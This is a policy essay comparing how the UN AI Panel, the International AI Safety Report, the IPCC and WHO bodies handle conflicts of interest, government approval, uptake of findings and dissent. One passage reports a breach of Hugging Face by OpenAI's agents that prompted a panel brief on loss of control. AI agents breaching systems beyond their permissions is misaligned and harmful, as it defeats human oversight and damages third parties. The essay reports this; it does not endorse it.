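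The UN's acknowledgment matters because Secretary-General António Guterres had assured the panel's members, in remarks published by the United Nations, that conflict-of-interest safeguards supported their independence. But acknowledging a conflict does not mean admitting that it influenced anyone. Safeguards are supposed to find conflicts, and a panel of 40 AI experts that reported none would be harder to believe. To show that these ties led to capture, a critic would need to identify a passage that the panel wrote, changed or left out because of them. The jobs and donors that the panel itself lists are well documented, but they don't show such an influence either.

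### Staff and topics

The panel's secretariat has no authority over the science, but its staff can still influence a report by writing first drafts, summarizing meetings and deciding which comments busy members see. A footnote in the July report makes the drafting staff answerable to the panel on content, but it does not mention the nine rapporteurs, who came from other parts of the UN, including UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the human rights office.

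Two passages in the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are favorable to the UN. The panel starts from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum on transboundary risks of this scale". It also suggests that a Global Fund on AI, which the Secretary-General had proposed, "may help" countries that lack computing power and expertise. Neither statement is a scientific finding, and the second comes close to recommending a policy, which the panel is not supposed to do.

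The members may simply have agreed with both statements, since people who apply to join a UN panel tend to think well of the UN. But this selection effect would bias the text in the same direction as pressure from the secretariat. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, objects to the fund for another reason. If it relied on computing power and expertise from the dominant technology companies, it would deepen the dependence it was meant to reduce.

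The choice of topics can matter as much as the wording. Tucker and colleagues could not tell why the panel had emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and given "much thinner treatment" to the inequalities that existing systems cause. They noted that this emphasis matches the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but they wanted the panel to publish how it ranks its priorities.

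This request is reasonable, although the critics may overstate the imbalance. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists seven areas, one of which combines security with environmental effects, while others cover the economy, human rights, and culture and child safety. However, the page gives the report's "central warning" as the failure of safeguards to keep up with AI's capabilities. Glenn's slides describe members, some affiliated with industry, who resisted giving hypothetical risks more space. If the slides are accurate, the final emphasis did not simply reflect what most members already worked on. Either a persuasive co-chair or strong evidence could have produced it.

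Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, finds a bias in the opposite direction. The panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", and Salvaggio argues that this wording leaves out the people who build and train them. Companies would benefit if policymakers forgot that people make the decisions behind these systems. But Salvaggio acknowledges that elsewhere in the report the panel names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm, which it would probably have left out if it were protecting developers.

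Tucker and Salvaggio thus suspect the same report of too much alarm about frontier AI and too much leniency toward the companies that build it. The two charges are compatible, because a warning about powerful machines can distract from the companies' conduct. But it would be hard to name one interest that had captured the report in both respects. McNeil argues more generally that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is always partly political. A rule about who may instruct the members cannot remove that political element.

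### Evidence from the companies under assessment

A company can influence a panel's findings without knowing any of its members, because much of the evidence on advanced AI comes from the companies themselves. The UN AI Panel acknowledges in its July report that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. It concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models released in 2025, so panels have few other sources of evidence.

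Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel nevertheless relies on such evidence for its claims about AI capabilities. Their examples are benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling. They call this material "developer-produced and developer-adjacent", a broad category. The panel took its chart of benchmark scores from Epoch AI, a research group that compiles results on many companies' models. An outside group can check a company's figures or run its own tests, but it usually can't examine a model the company hasn't released.

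The evidence could be biased in either direction. A company selling a model has reason to choose tests on which the model does well, which would lead a panel to overestimate AI's abilities. It has less reason to search for dangerous behavior or publish what it finds, which would lead the panel to underestimate the risks. Some developers do publish alarming results about their own models, perhaps out of conviction or because it makes them look responsible. A panel can't correct for these biases just by slightly raising every estimate of danger.

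Neither personal capacity nor government representation solves the problem of relying on company evidence. A panel of delegates would read the same company reports, although some governments could add results from their own testing institutes. The EU's panel has a way to request company documents. Panels without one can at least label each finding by who produced the evidence and whether anyone independent has repeated it. Tucker and colleagues similarly say that the panel should explain how it weighs the source of its evidence.

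### What can disclosure do?

The WHO's handling of the 2009 influenza pandemic shows how much damage secrecy can do even when a later review finds no wrongdoing. That June, the WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared a pandemic on the advice of an emergency committee. A lot of money depended on the decision, because the declaration triggered some governments' vaccine contracts. The WHO kept every committee member's name secret except the chair's, to protect members from outside pressure.

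A year later, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter published *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (2010), an investigation by the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. They reported that scientists who had helped to prepare the WHO's pandemic guidance had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from it, and that the WHO had not published these interests. The best-documented ties concerned guidance from 2004, not the committee's advice in 2009, but because the WHO kept the committee members' names secret, the public could not check whether they had similar ties. The WHO released the names and the members' declared interests only after the pandemic was over.

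A review committee chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg reported in 2011. It found no evidence of malfeasance and noted that critics had produced no direct evidence of commercial influence on the WHO's decisions. It also criticized the WHO for keeping the experts' names confidential and for lacking an adequate, open system for handling their conflicts of interest. Because the WHO had convened the review, determined critics were unlikely to accept its findings as final. Publishing the experts' names and interests in 2009 would have let people argue about the facts while the WHO was still making its decisions, though it would not have removed the ties.

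Scientific bodies now differ mainly in who can see the declarations. Tucker and colleagues compare three of these bodies, and the two newer AI panels can be compared in the same way.

| Body | What happens to members' declarations of interests? |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone can search a database of individual forms |
| EU AI Act panel | The Commission publishes them |
| WHO | It discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
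| IPCC | A standing committee reviews them in confidence |
| UN AI Panel | Members must disclose their interests, but the panel has not published the declarations |

Experts may be more forthcoming about a spouse's shares or a possible job offer if their declarations are confidential, and a review committee can act on what it learns. Public declarations let journalists and rival scientists find omissions that a friendly committee might miss, and show readers which ties the institution considered acceptable. Tucker and colleagues prefer public declarations for the UN AI Panel but say they are insufficient without a standing committee and rules on when a member must step aside.

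Most of the routes to capture described here would remain open even with complete disclosure. Readers cannot tell from a declaration how far to discount a member's opinion. Declarations also do not cover the conditions attached to a donor's gift, the reasons for choosing a topic or the results a company chose not to publish. Anyone who dislikes a finding can misuse the declarations by searching them for a reason to dismiss it. An argument about whether people could lose control of an AI system should be judged on the evidence, whoever pays the person making it.

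Disclosure is most useful when it leads to a decision about what a member may work on. According to Kahl, the UN assessed each candidate's declaration before nomination and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal from particular matters. That is more than the panel's critics acknowledged. But the panel has not published a list of recusals, so readers of a passage about Google's or Meta's models can't tell whether the members who work for those companies helped to write it.

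## Do governments act more on findings they have approved?

Many defenders of government approval accept that it costs a panel some candor. They think the price is worth paying because governments are more likely to act on findings they have agreed to. Testing this claim is difficult partly because people use the word "uptake" for at least four different things:

- A government endorses a report when it formally welcomes it or lets the panel list the country as a supporter.
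- It cites a report when officials quote it in a speech, on a web page or in a policy paper.
- It accepts a report's facts in negotiation when its delegates stop disputing them and argue about what to do instead.
- It changes policy when it adopts a law, rule or budget that it would not otherwise have adopted.

Governments can easily endorse and cite a report. Policy changes matter most for catastrophic risk, but they are the hardest response to attribute to a report, because ministers who cite it may have decided on the policy before reading it.

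### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

The best-known theoretical case for involving governments comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), who argued in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* that scientific information is likely to influence decisions only if the people concerned see it as credible, salient and legitimate. Information is credible if its evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate, salient if it bears on the decisions people have to make, and legitimate if those who produced it respected different values, avoided bias and treated opposing views fairly.

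Salience, credibility and legitimacy are all matters of perception, so one government may see a report as legitimate while another does not. Cash and colleagues also warned that efforts to improve one usually weaken the others somewhat. Line-by-line approval, for example, may make a summary more legitimate to the governments in the room but less credible to scientists who learn what the delegates removed.

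Representation is supposed to make assessments legitimate in the eyes of governments. Governments replaced the small advisory group on greenhouse gases with the IPCC partly because many countries did not trust assessments they had no part in. Oweke argues similarly about the UN AI Panel, writing that governments grant legitimacy to institutions they consider responsive to their priorities and representative of different national circumstances, and that scientific findings can become irrelevant to governments if they are produced in complete isolation from them.

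Approval might also work because a delegate who agreed to a sentence in October will find it awkward to call it false in December, a reason that has little to do with fairness. An incident in 2018 tested almost exactly this situation.

### The report that four governments would not welcome

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Their delegates approved the report's Summary for Policymakers line by line in October 2018. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, small island states and many others wanted the conference to "welcome" the report. Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The conference works by consensus, so it dropped the disputed text.

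All four governments belonged to the IPCC, and any of them could have delayed the summary in October. The US State Department said it was willing to note the report and thank the scientists, but that welcoming the report would amount to endorsing it, and the United States had not endorsed the findings. The American government therefore treated approval of a summary only as permission for the IPCC to publish it. The conference's final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it.

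At the 2021 conference in Glasgow, nearly 200 governments, including the four that had refused to endorse the report, recognized that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting global carbon dioxide emissions 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around the middle of the century. Both figures match the summary that delegates had approved in South Korea in 2018. But the United States had changed presidents in the meantime, which probably affected its position more than anything its delegates had agreed to in 2018.

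Britain went further and changed its law. A week after the IPCC published the report, ministers asked the Committee on Climate Change, an independent panel of appointed experts that advises them, to reconsider the country's long-term target. The committee recommended net zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made this the legal target in June 2019. Britain had approved the IPCC's summary, but so had the four governments that refused to welcome it, so approval cannot explain why Britain acted and they did not. The new target also followed directly from the committee's advice, which no foreign government had approved.

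Governments have fought over whether the IPCC's next main volumes should be ready for the 2028 review, which is some indirect evidence that approved findings matter. They would have little reason to fight so hard over the date if they expected negotiators to ignore the contents. But the dispute also shows that control over a panel can reduce uptake. Delegates who cannot remove a finding may still be able to delay it until after the decision it was meant to inform, and a late report is less salient even if it is legitimate.

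### Is there any systematic evidence?

The most thorough comparison is still *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), a book of case studies edited by Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson, which covers assessments of subjects such as climate change and acid rain. The editors concluded that an assessment's influence varied a great deal between audiences and depended more on how it was produced, including who took part, than on the finished report. This supports the idea that participation helps, but the case studies did not separate the effect of government approval from that of other forms of participation, such as reviewing a draft or having scientists from one's own country among the authors. Some of the editors had also developed the theory that the book used to explain its results.

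The Montreal Protocol of 1987 suggests that governments do not need to approve findings to act on them. Under the treaty, expert panels regularly report to governments on the state of the ozone layer and on alternatives to the chemicals that damage it. Governments nominate many members of the technology panel, but the members serve in a personal capacity. Delegates do not approve the panels' reports line by line, yet they have repeatedly tightened the treaty. In 1990, they agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons by 2000, and in 1992, they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

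The ozone case shows that governments will sometimes make expensive decisions based on reports whose wording they did not control, provided that the treaty gives them a regular occasion to consider the evidence. But ozone was an easier problem in some respects, because a fairly small number of companies made the chemicals and substitutes were becoming available, so the case does not show that approval is useless on harder problems.

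### How much support does the UN AI Panel have?

Governments do not approve the findings of the UN AI Panel or the International AI Safety Report. These two cases can therefore show how much governments act on findings they have not approved, but not how much more they would have acted if they had approved them.

The General Assembly created the UN AI Panel by consensus in August 2025, but the consensus hid a serious disagreement. The United States let the AI resolution pass, though it was willing to vote alone. At the same meeting, it cast the only vote against a resolution on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. A month later, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government would "totally reject all efforts by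 international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports.

In February 2026, when the Assembly was due to appoint the panel's members, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The result was 117 in favor and two against, with two abstentions, so 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote either way. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the reasons of two of the four governments that withheld their support:

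| Government | Vote | Reason given in the Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The panel and the Global Dialogue are a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" |
| Paraguay | Against | None reported |
| Ukraine | Abstained | It supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert whom Russia nominated |
| Tunisia | Abstained | None reported |

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of technologies that would "determine economic and strategic competition". Giving governments a vote on the panel's text would not have answered this objection, because she did not think AI governance was the UN's business. Desmarais writes in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that the United States nevertheless has two "representatives" on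 the panel. They are American professors who serve in a personal capacity, not as delegates.

The panel's supporters had different ideas about what would make it legitimate. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and several other countries, said the panel's independence would be essential to its legitimacy. Britain agreed and asked the members to publish their working procedures. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, emphasized that those countries should be fairly included in shaping AI governance. Institutional representation might improve inclusion but make the panel less independent.

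### The American absence from the Safety Report

The United States did not back the 2026 International AI Safety Report, although the first edition, published in January 2025, had listed its Department of Commerce. According to Bengio, American officials commented on drafts of the new edition but declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to something in the text or were withdrawing from another international project. The United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

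The refusal did not stop or change the report, and the other governments' support may not mean much. Bengio and colleagues state that neither the report nor its Expert Advisory Panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. China and the EU could therefore both support it without agreeing on what to do about loss of control, or whether to do anything.

The Australian government's page on Bengio's report is an example of the mildest kind of uptake. It summarizes the findings, names the Australians who contributed, and notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The page helps Australian officials find the evidence but does not commit them to using it.

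### What governments asked the UN panel for

Bengio and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, less than two weeks before the UN AI Panel published its first report. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, records speeches by more than 30 delegations, but none by the United States. The speeches show what the delegations wanted from the panel, but not whether governments accepted its findings, which they had not yet seen.

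Delegations disagreed about whether the panel should recommend policies. The bloc of developing countries asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China, Kenya and the Philippines also expected recommendations. Switzerland did not want any. India had aligned itself with the bloc's statement but warned the panel against "policy prescription". Bengio replied that the panel would make no recommendations because they would quickly politicize its work.

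Ressa gave the same reason at the report's launch on 1 July. According to the United Nations transcript, she said the report's restraint made it "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". In Cash and colleagues' terms, the panel gave up some salience to protect its legitimacy. This choice may be sensible, but it means the report does not tell ministers what to do about loss of control.

At a summit session in India in February, Bengio proposed that scientists use the International AI Safety Report to describe possible policies and their likely consequences without choosing between them, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Governments might find such a section more useful than a description of the risks alone, but they would also have more reason to argue about it, since leaving out an option can look like a recommendation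 against it.

The delegations in New York also tried to influence the panel's emphasis. India said that risks should not become its "sole focus" and asked for equal attention to how developing countries could benefit from AI. South Korea wanted governance to be "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven". But France urged the members not to be afraid of raising the alarm. Russia insisted that the panel stay out of military matters but asked how to keep AI under human oversight, particularly when AI systems help build their successors. The governments that worried about too much attention to risk did not dispute that the risks were real.

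The EU suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, including the environment, children, cybersecurity and malicious use of AI by non-state actors. Ressa said that the panel had already discussed briefs on the environment and child safety. An incident that summer had made loss of control urgent, so the first brief was about that, although the EU had not listed it as a separate subject. A plenary that had to agree on the topic in advance would probably have found it harder to respond so quickly.

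Britain asked how the panel would avoid duplicating the International AI Safety Report. Ressa answered that the panel had relied on that report's synthesis of AI's capabilities and risks. That report has therefore influenced a UN document that goes to every government, including those that never nominated anyone to comment on the Safety Report.

### From Geneva to the Security Council

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes consultations before the meeting that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI. Most of the other groups put safety first.

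Neither kind of panel can easily solve this problem of salience. A government may believe that loss of control is possible, and trust the people who say so, but still care more about whether its hospitals can afford to use AI. If such governments had to approve the text, they might well ask for more about capacity-building and less about catastrophic risk. They could fairly argue that the panel's mandate covers opportunities as well as risks.

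The United States took part in Geneva at the working level. Its delegate, a White House adviser, talked about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The EU's delegate stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Neither had to accept the panel's findings to attend the dialogue.

Tanner and colleagues also summarize a private discussion held on 23 July. Some participants thought the panel's report had widened the UN's conversation beyond capacity-building to include safety and security. They also saw international forums converging on the same risks, partly because of the panel's report and the International AI Safety Report. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract. The remarks are anonymous. Many countries were already worried about cyberattacks and deepfakes, so the reports may have given governments a common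 vocabulary for those concerns.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had a more powerful audience by September, when the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI on the 23rd. Two days earlier, as world leaders gathered in New York, the panel had released a brief early, in unedited form. The brief, on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of "collective security", which is the Security Council's responsibility.

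Bengio addressed the meeting, as did Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and international agreements on safer designs. Altman also wanted better incident reporting, and Amodei proposed ways for states to evaluate frontier AI and verify its capabilities. The panel's co-chair had the Council's attention, but so did two companies under assessment. Their agreement with Bengio does not commit any of the Council's 15 members.

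*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio also called for licensing of frontier AI. This was his own opinion, not a finding of the panel, but an audience that has just heard him introduced as its co-chair may not distinguish the two. The American government had particular reason to object, because an executive order President Donald Trump signed in June expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

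### Laws that draw on the reports

The clearest candidate for a change of policy is SB 53, a Californian law that sets rules for developers of the most advanced AI models. Participants in the July discussion said that its incident-reporting provisions draw on both a frontier AI report that California had commissioned and the International AI Safety Report. The state enacted SB 53 in September 2025, so it could have used only the first edition of the international report. If the participants were right, the legislature used that report even though California does not nominate anyone to the Expert Advisory Panel and approved none of the text.

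The same participants said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) also appear in Chinese AI law. China nominates a member of the Expert Advisory Panel, which is consistent with the idea that governments are more likely to use a report they were involved in. But borrowing a classification is less significant than acting on a finding, and the participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence. Tanner and colleagues do not identify the legal provisions, so it is hard to tell how much the report influenced the law.

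In Europe, the report's influence is hard to separate from that of its chair, Bengio. He led one of the working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Ideas found in both documents may have reached the code through him rather than through the report. A government can get much of the benefit of a scientific assessment by hiring the people who wrote it.

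Some apparent examples are weaker evidence. At the session in India, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said policymakers must turn an understanding of AI safety into workable guardrails. She mentioned a new law that requires online services to remove harmful content, including AI-generated images, once notified of it. But Singapore had introduced the law the year before, and she did not say that it was based on the International AI Safety Report.

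A government can evidently take some action on frontier AI while refusing to endorse either panel. The American executive order created a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the federal government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Trump signed it four months after his government had declined to back the International AI Safety Report and a month before the UN AI Panel's first report appeared.

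No known law or budget relies on the UN AI Panel's own report, but the report is only five months old, so this is weak evidence of how much influence it will eventually have.

### Why climate and AI are hard to compare

The comparison rests on very few cases, and they differ in more than government approval. The IPCC has had decades to build a reputation, while the first International AI Safety Report is less than two years old. Climate negotiators also meet every year under a treaty, where they can regularly accept or dispute the IPCC's findings. AI has no comparable treaty, and the Global Dialogue is currently due to meet only once more. If governments rarely cite the UN AI Panel's findings in binding agreements, that may be because there are few such agreements to negotiate.

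Governments also choose which bodies to join and support. A government that already worries about AI risk is more likely to nominate someone to the Expert Advisory Panel and more likely to regulate AI, even if the nomination has no effect on its policy. Comparing the number of AI laws in participating and non-participating countries would therefore exaggerate the benefit of taking part.

Comparing one government's behavior in several settings removes some of these differences. The United States could insist on changes to any sentence of an IPCC summary, but in January 2026 it announced its withdrawal. A month later, it voted against a UN panel whose text it could not change. The right to approve findings was evidently not enough to keep this administration involved. But this is one government in an unusual period, and the right may matter more to undecided governments.

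A better test would compare findings within a single IPCC report. Researchers could check whether negotiators and ministries later used findings in the approved summary more often than equally important ones that appeared only in the chapters. This would hold the subject, authors and governments constant. Researchers would still have to account for which findings were left out, because delegates tend to delete the ones they like least, and governments would probably have been slower to act on those anyway.

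## How do panels record disagreement?

The members of a panel may all accept that people could lose control of an AI system and still disagree about whether this is a remote possibility or a likely one. They publish a single text, so they need a rule for deciding what goes into it, and they may also want to tell readers where they disagreed. The common ways of doing this all leave out some information about the members' views.

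| Method | What readers learn | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Nobody objected firmly enough to block the text | Stronger statements that most members supported |
| Broad consensus | Most members accept most of the text | How many disagreed, and with what |
| Chair's decision | Who is responsible for the wording | Whether the other writers would have chosen it |
| Majority vote | How many members took each side | How sure they were, and why |
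| Stated range of views | The competing positions | How many experts hold each one |
| Confidence terms | How strong the authors jointly think the evidence is | The individual judgments behind the term |
| Footnote | Someone objected to a particular sentence | Objectors who gave way, and sometimes the reasons |
| Signed dissent | Who disagreed, and why | Members who had doubts but did not sign |
| Removal of a name | A member would not put their name to the report | Which part the member rejected, and why |
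| Anonymous survey of probabilities | How far apart the members' estimates are | Who gave which estimate, and why |

Many panels combine several methods. The International AI Safety Report, for example, uses a chair's decision, with footnotes for government nominees who still disagree. The UN AI Panel uses broad consensus with a general disclaimer.

### How often would a sentence survive?

The decision rule can matter as much as whom the members represent. The following example and its probabilities are invented.

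Suppose a draft contains the sentence "Current tests cannot rule out a loss of control." All 195 delegations to an intergovernmental panel have to accept it, and each has a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is:

0.99^195 ≈ 0.14

Each delegation is almost certain to accept the sentence, but it survives only about 14% of the time.

Now suppose that 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity vote on the same sentence, which needs 80% support, or 32 votes. Each expert supports it with a probability of 70%, again independently. On average it gets 28 votes, four too few. To find the chance that it survives, add up the probabilities of exactly 32 votes, exactly 33 and so on up to 40:

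Σ (from k = 32 to 40) C(40, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(40−k) ≈ 0.11

C(40, k) is the number of ways to pick k supporters out of 40 people. The experts keep the sentence about 11% of the time, slightly less often than the delegates, although nobody can instruct the experts. The results are very different if both groups use the same rule.

| Who decides? | Everyone must accept | 80% must support | More than half must support |
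|---|---|---|---|
| 195 delegations, each 99% likely to accept | 14% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 40 experts, each 70% likely to support | Less than one in a million | 11% | 99% |

Under unanimity, the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each delegation objected only one time in a thousand, the sentence would pass 82% of the time. With the original 1% chance of objecting and 107 delegations in the room, as in Berlin in 2014, it would pass 34% of the time.

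The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because governments with similar interests tend to object to the same sentences. If the 195 delegations formed 15 blocs, and each bloc independently objected 1% of the time, a sentence would survive 86% of the time. Under unanimity, correlated objections block fewer sentences because more of them fall on the same ones.

Experts' views are also correlated, since they read the same studies. Suppose that half of all draft sentences have strong evidence and half have weak evidence, and that each expert has a 90% chance of supporting a sentence in the first group and a 50% chance of supporting one in the second. The average is still 70%, but now about 49% of sentences reach 32 votes, almost all of them from the group with strong evidence. A panel ought to work this way, but experts who trained in the same few laboratories may also share the same mistakes,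 and 40 votes from such a group are much weaker evidence than 40 independent judgments.

When delegations bargain, one may withdraw its objection in return for a weaker verb or a concession elsewhere, so a sentence on the topic survives more often than the calculation suggests, though perhaps not in its original form. But delegates who know that an objection can win them something have a reason to raise more of them. Drafters also have to satisfy the most reluctant delegation under unanimity, whereas under an 80% rule they can ignore the eight most reluctant experts and look for wording that wins over the few who are nearly persuaded.

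### Objections that governments put on record

The IPCC's principles require delegates to make every effort to reach consensus, but if they fail, they can explain their differing views and have them recorded on request. *Aspiring to consensus* (Skea, 2025), a conference talk by IPCC chair Jim Skea, gives examples, including two governments that used footnotes to record their disagreement in the 2007 summary on mitigation.

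That summary estimated that nuclear power could supply 18% of the world's electricity in 2030 if emitting carbon dioxide cost up to $50 a ton. The footnote reads "Austria could not agree with this statement." Readers could only guess at the reason, though Austrians had voted against nuclear power in a 1978 referendum. Tuvalu objected to a reference to the "low costs" of forest projects, and readers could check its objection because it cited a page of the full report, according to which costs rise significantly once other uses of the land are taken into account.

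In both cases, the sentence stayed in the summary. A government that wants a finding removed therefore has little reason to accept a footnote, which leaves the finding in place and shows publicly who objected to it. The delegates in Berlin got much more by insisting on deletion.

Footnotes can also end an argument by defining a term. Skea gives this use the heading "Beam me out of here." In the latest mitigation report, a footnote defines "unabated," the word that Saudi Arabia kept asking to add. Capturing at least 90% of a power plant's carbon dioxide, for example, counts as abatement. The definition is useful, but readers can't tell from it that delegates fought over the word. Another footnote, in the volume on impacts and adaptation, says that scientists are still debating the term "nature-based solutions."

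Governments also make formal reservations. When the IPCC finished its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, Saudi Arabia declared its "substantial disagreement" with references to national climate pledges. It said governments had agreed to leave those references out when they approved the outline. The United States declined to endorse the findings and complained that the authors had substantially revised parts of the report after the last full review.

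Under the IPCC's principles, differing views on science belong in the scientific document, while those on policy or procedure go into the report of the session. Delegates must also agree on the session report, and Skea notes that at the panel's 62nd session, in early 2025, they did not agree on the report of the 61st.

The principles allow governments to settle procedural questions by vote, under the general regulations of the World Meteorological Organization. But governments have been reluctant to outvote one another. In late 2025, delegates again failed to agree on a timetable for the next assessment and adopted a measure that let work continue for another year (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

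### What does "high confidence" mean?

Individual experts decide how to describe disagreement in the chapters of an IPCC report. Under the IPCC's procedures, they should identify "disparate views" with significant scientific or technical support and give the arguments for them. They must also record valid views that they can't reconcile with the consensus. But the same experts judge which views are valid, so an unpopular view may be left out unless some of the experts who reject it still consider it valid.

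Authors also use standard terms that the IPCC defined in a 2010 guidance note. To choose a level of confidence, they first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five levels, from very low to very high. "Agreement" here refers mainly to agreement in the scientific literature, not to a vote among the authors.

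Where the evidence allows a probability, authors can use a second scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

These terms are much better than undefined words such as "possible" or "significant," which readers interpret very differently. They can also show experts becoming more certain over several reports. In 1995, the IPCC wrote that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate. By 2007, it had "very high confidence" that human activities had warmed the planet, and its latest assessment called this unequivocal.

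The ranges are wide, however, and the scale works poorly for catastrophic risk. Suppose one author thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1% and another thinks it is 9%. Both can accept "very unlikely," although one estimate is 90 times the other and they would probably justify very different policies. The phrase also sounds reassuring, even though it can mean a chance of one in eleven, a risk of crashing that few people would knowingly accept when boarding an aircraft.

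The terms can also be hard to understand. Skea criticizes the "over-enthusiastic" use of likelihood language in a 2014 sentence about paths that are "at least about as likely as not" to keep warming below 2°C. The meaning of the terms has also changed. In 2007, "medium confidence" meant about a five in ten chance of being right, while the 2010 guidance does not assign numbers to confidence levels.

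A standard term is also reliable only if the work behind it is sound. In 2007, the IPCC described the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 as "very high." The claim was badly wrong, and in 2010 the IPCC's leaders expressed regret that its standards of evidence had not been applied properly.

### The ice sheets nobody could put a number on

Experts sometimes cannot agree on any number. In a well-known case, the IPCC projected in 2007 that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 meters between the end of the 20th century and the 2090s, depending partly on emissions. That range left out rapid changes in ice flow.

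The IPCC (2007) declined to give an upper bound for sea-level rise by 2100. It said that the top of the range would be 0.1 to 0.2 meters higher if the flow of ice increased in proportion to warming, and that larger values were possible. Elsewhere in the assessment, however, it expressed medium confidence that a further 1–4°C of warming would melt at least part of the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly the West Antarctic one, over centuries to millennia, raising the sea by four to six meters or more.

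The previous assessment, in 2001, had given a range of up to 0.88 meters, using different dates and methods. The panel had since become less sure about the ice, but someone who compared only the highest figures could have concluded that the problem had shrunk.

In *The rapid disintegration of projections*, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) used interviews and IPCC documents to find out why the earlier consensus on West Antarctica had collapsed. They attributed the collapse partly to new information and partly to how the IPCC chose people for its writing groups and how those people worked together. By their account, a different set of equally qualified experts might have produced a numerical estimate.

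All three researchers also contributed to the "least drama" study, so the two papers are not independent evidence that the IPCC is too cautious. The IPCC in 2007 also had a reasonable defense. Glaciers had begun to speed up in ways that existing models could not reproduce, and an invented upper bound might have misled coastal planners more than the lack of one.

Later reports filled the gap in stages. In 2013, the IPCC included an estimate for rapid ice flow in its main projections of sea level rise, which ranged from 0.26 to 0.82 meters for the last two decades of the century. It warned separately that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a meter. In 2021, its likely ranges ran from 0.28 to 1.01 meters by 2100, depending on emissions. It added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two meters under very high emissions.

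The 2021 solution seems the best of the three. Planners who can tolerate some flooding can use the likely range, while someone siting a nuclear power station knows about the two meters and how weak the evidence for it is. Where the models disagreed, the researchers based the low-confidence figure partly on individual estimates from a survey of 22 ice-sheet specialists, weighted by how well each person did on test questions.

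### The origins of COVID-19

The WHO's Director-General set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO) in 2021. In its work on the origins of COVID-19, the group faced both missing evidence and a dispute among its members. Its 27 members served in a personal capacity. Under the WHO's *Terms of Reference for the Scientific Advisory Group* (2021), they would normally make recommendations by consensus. If exceptional circumstances prevented consensus, the meeting report would reflect minority opinions. Their deliberations were strictly confidential, and the WHO decided whether to publish their reports.

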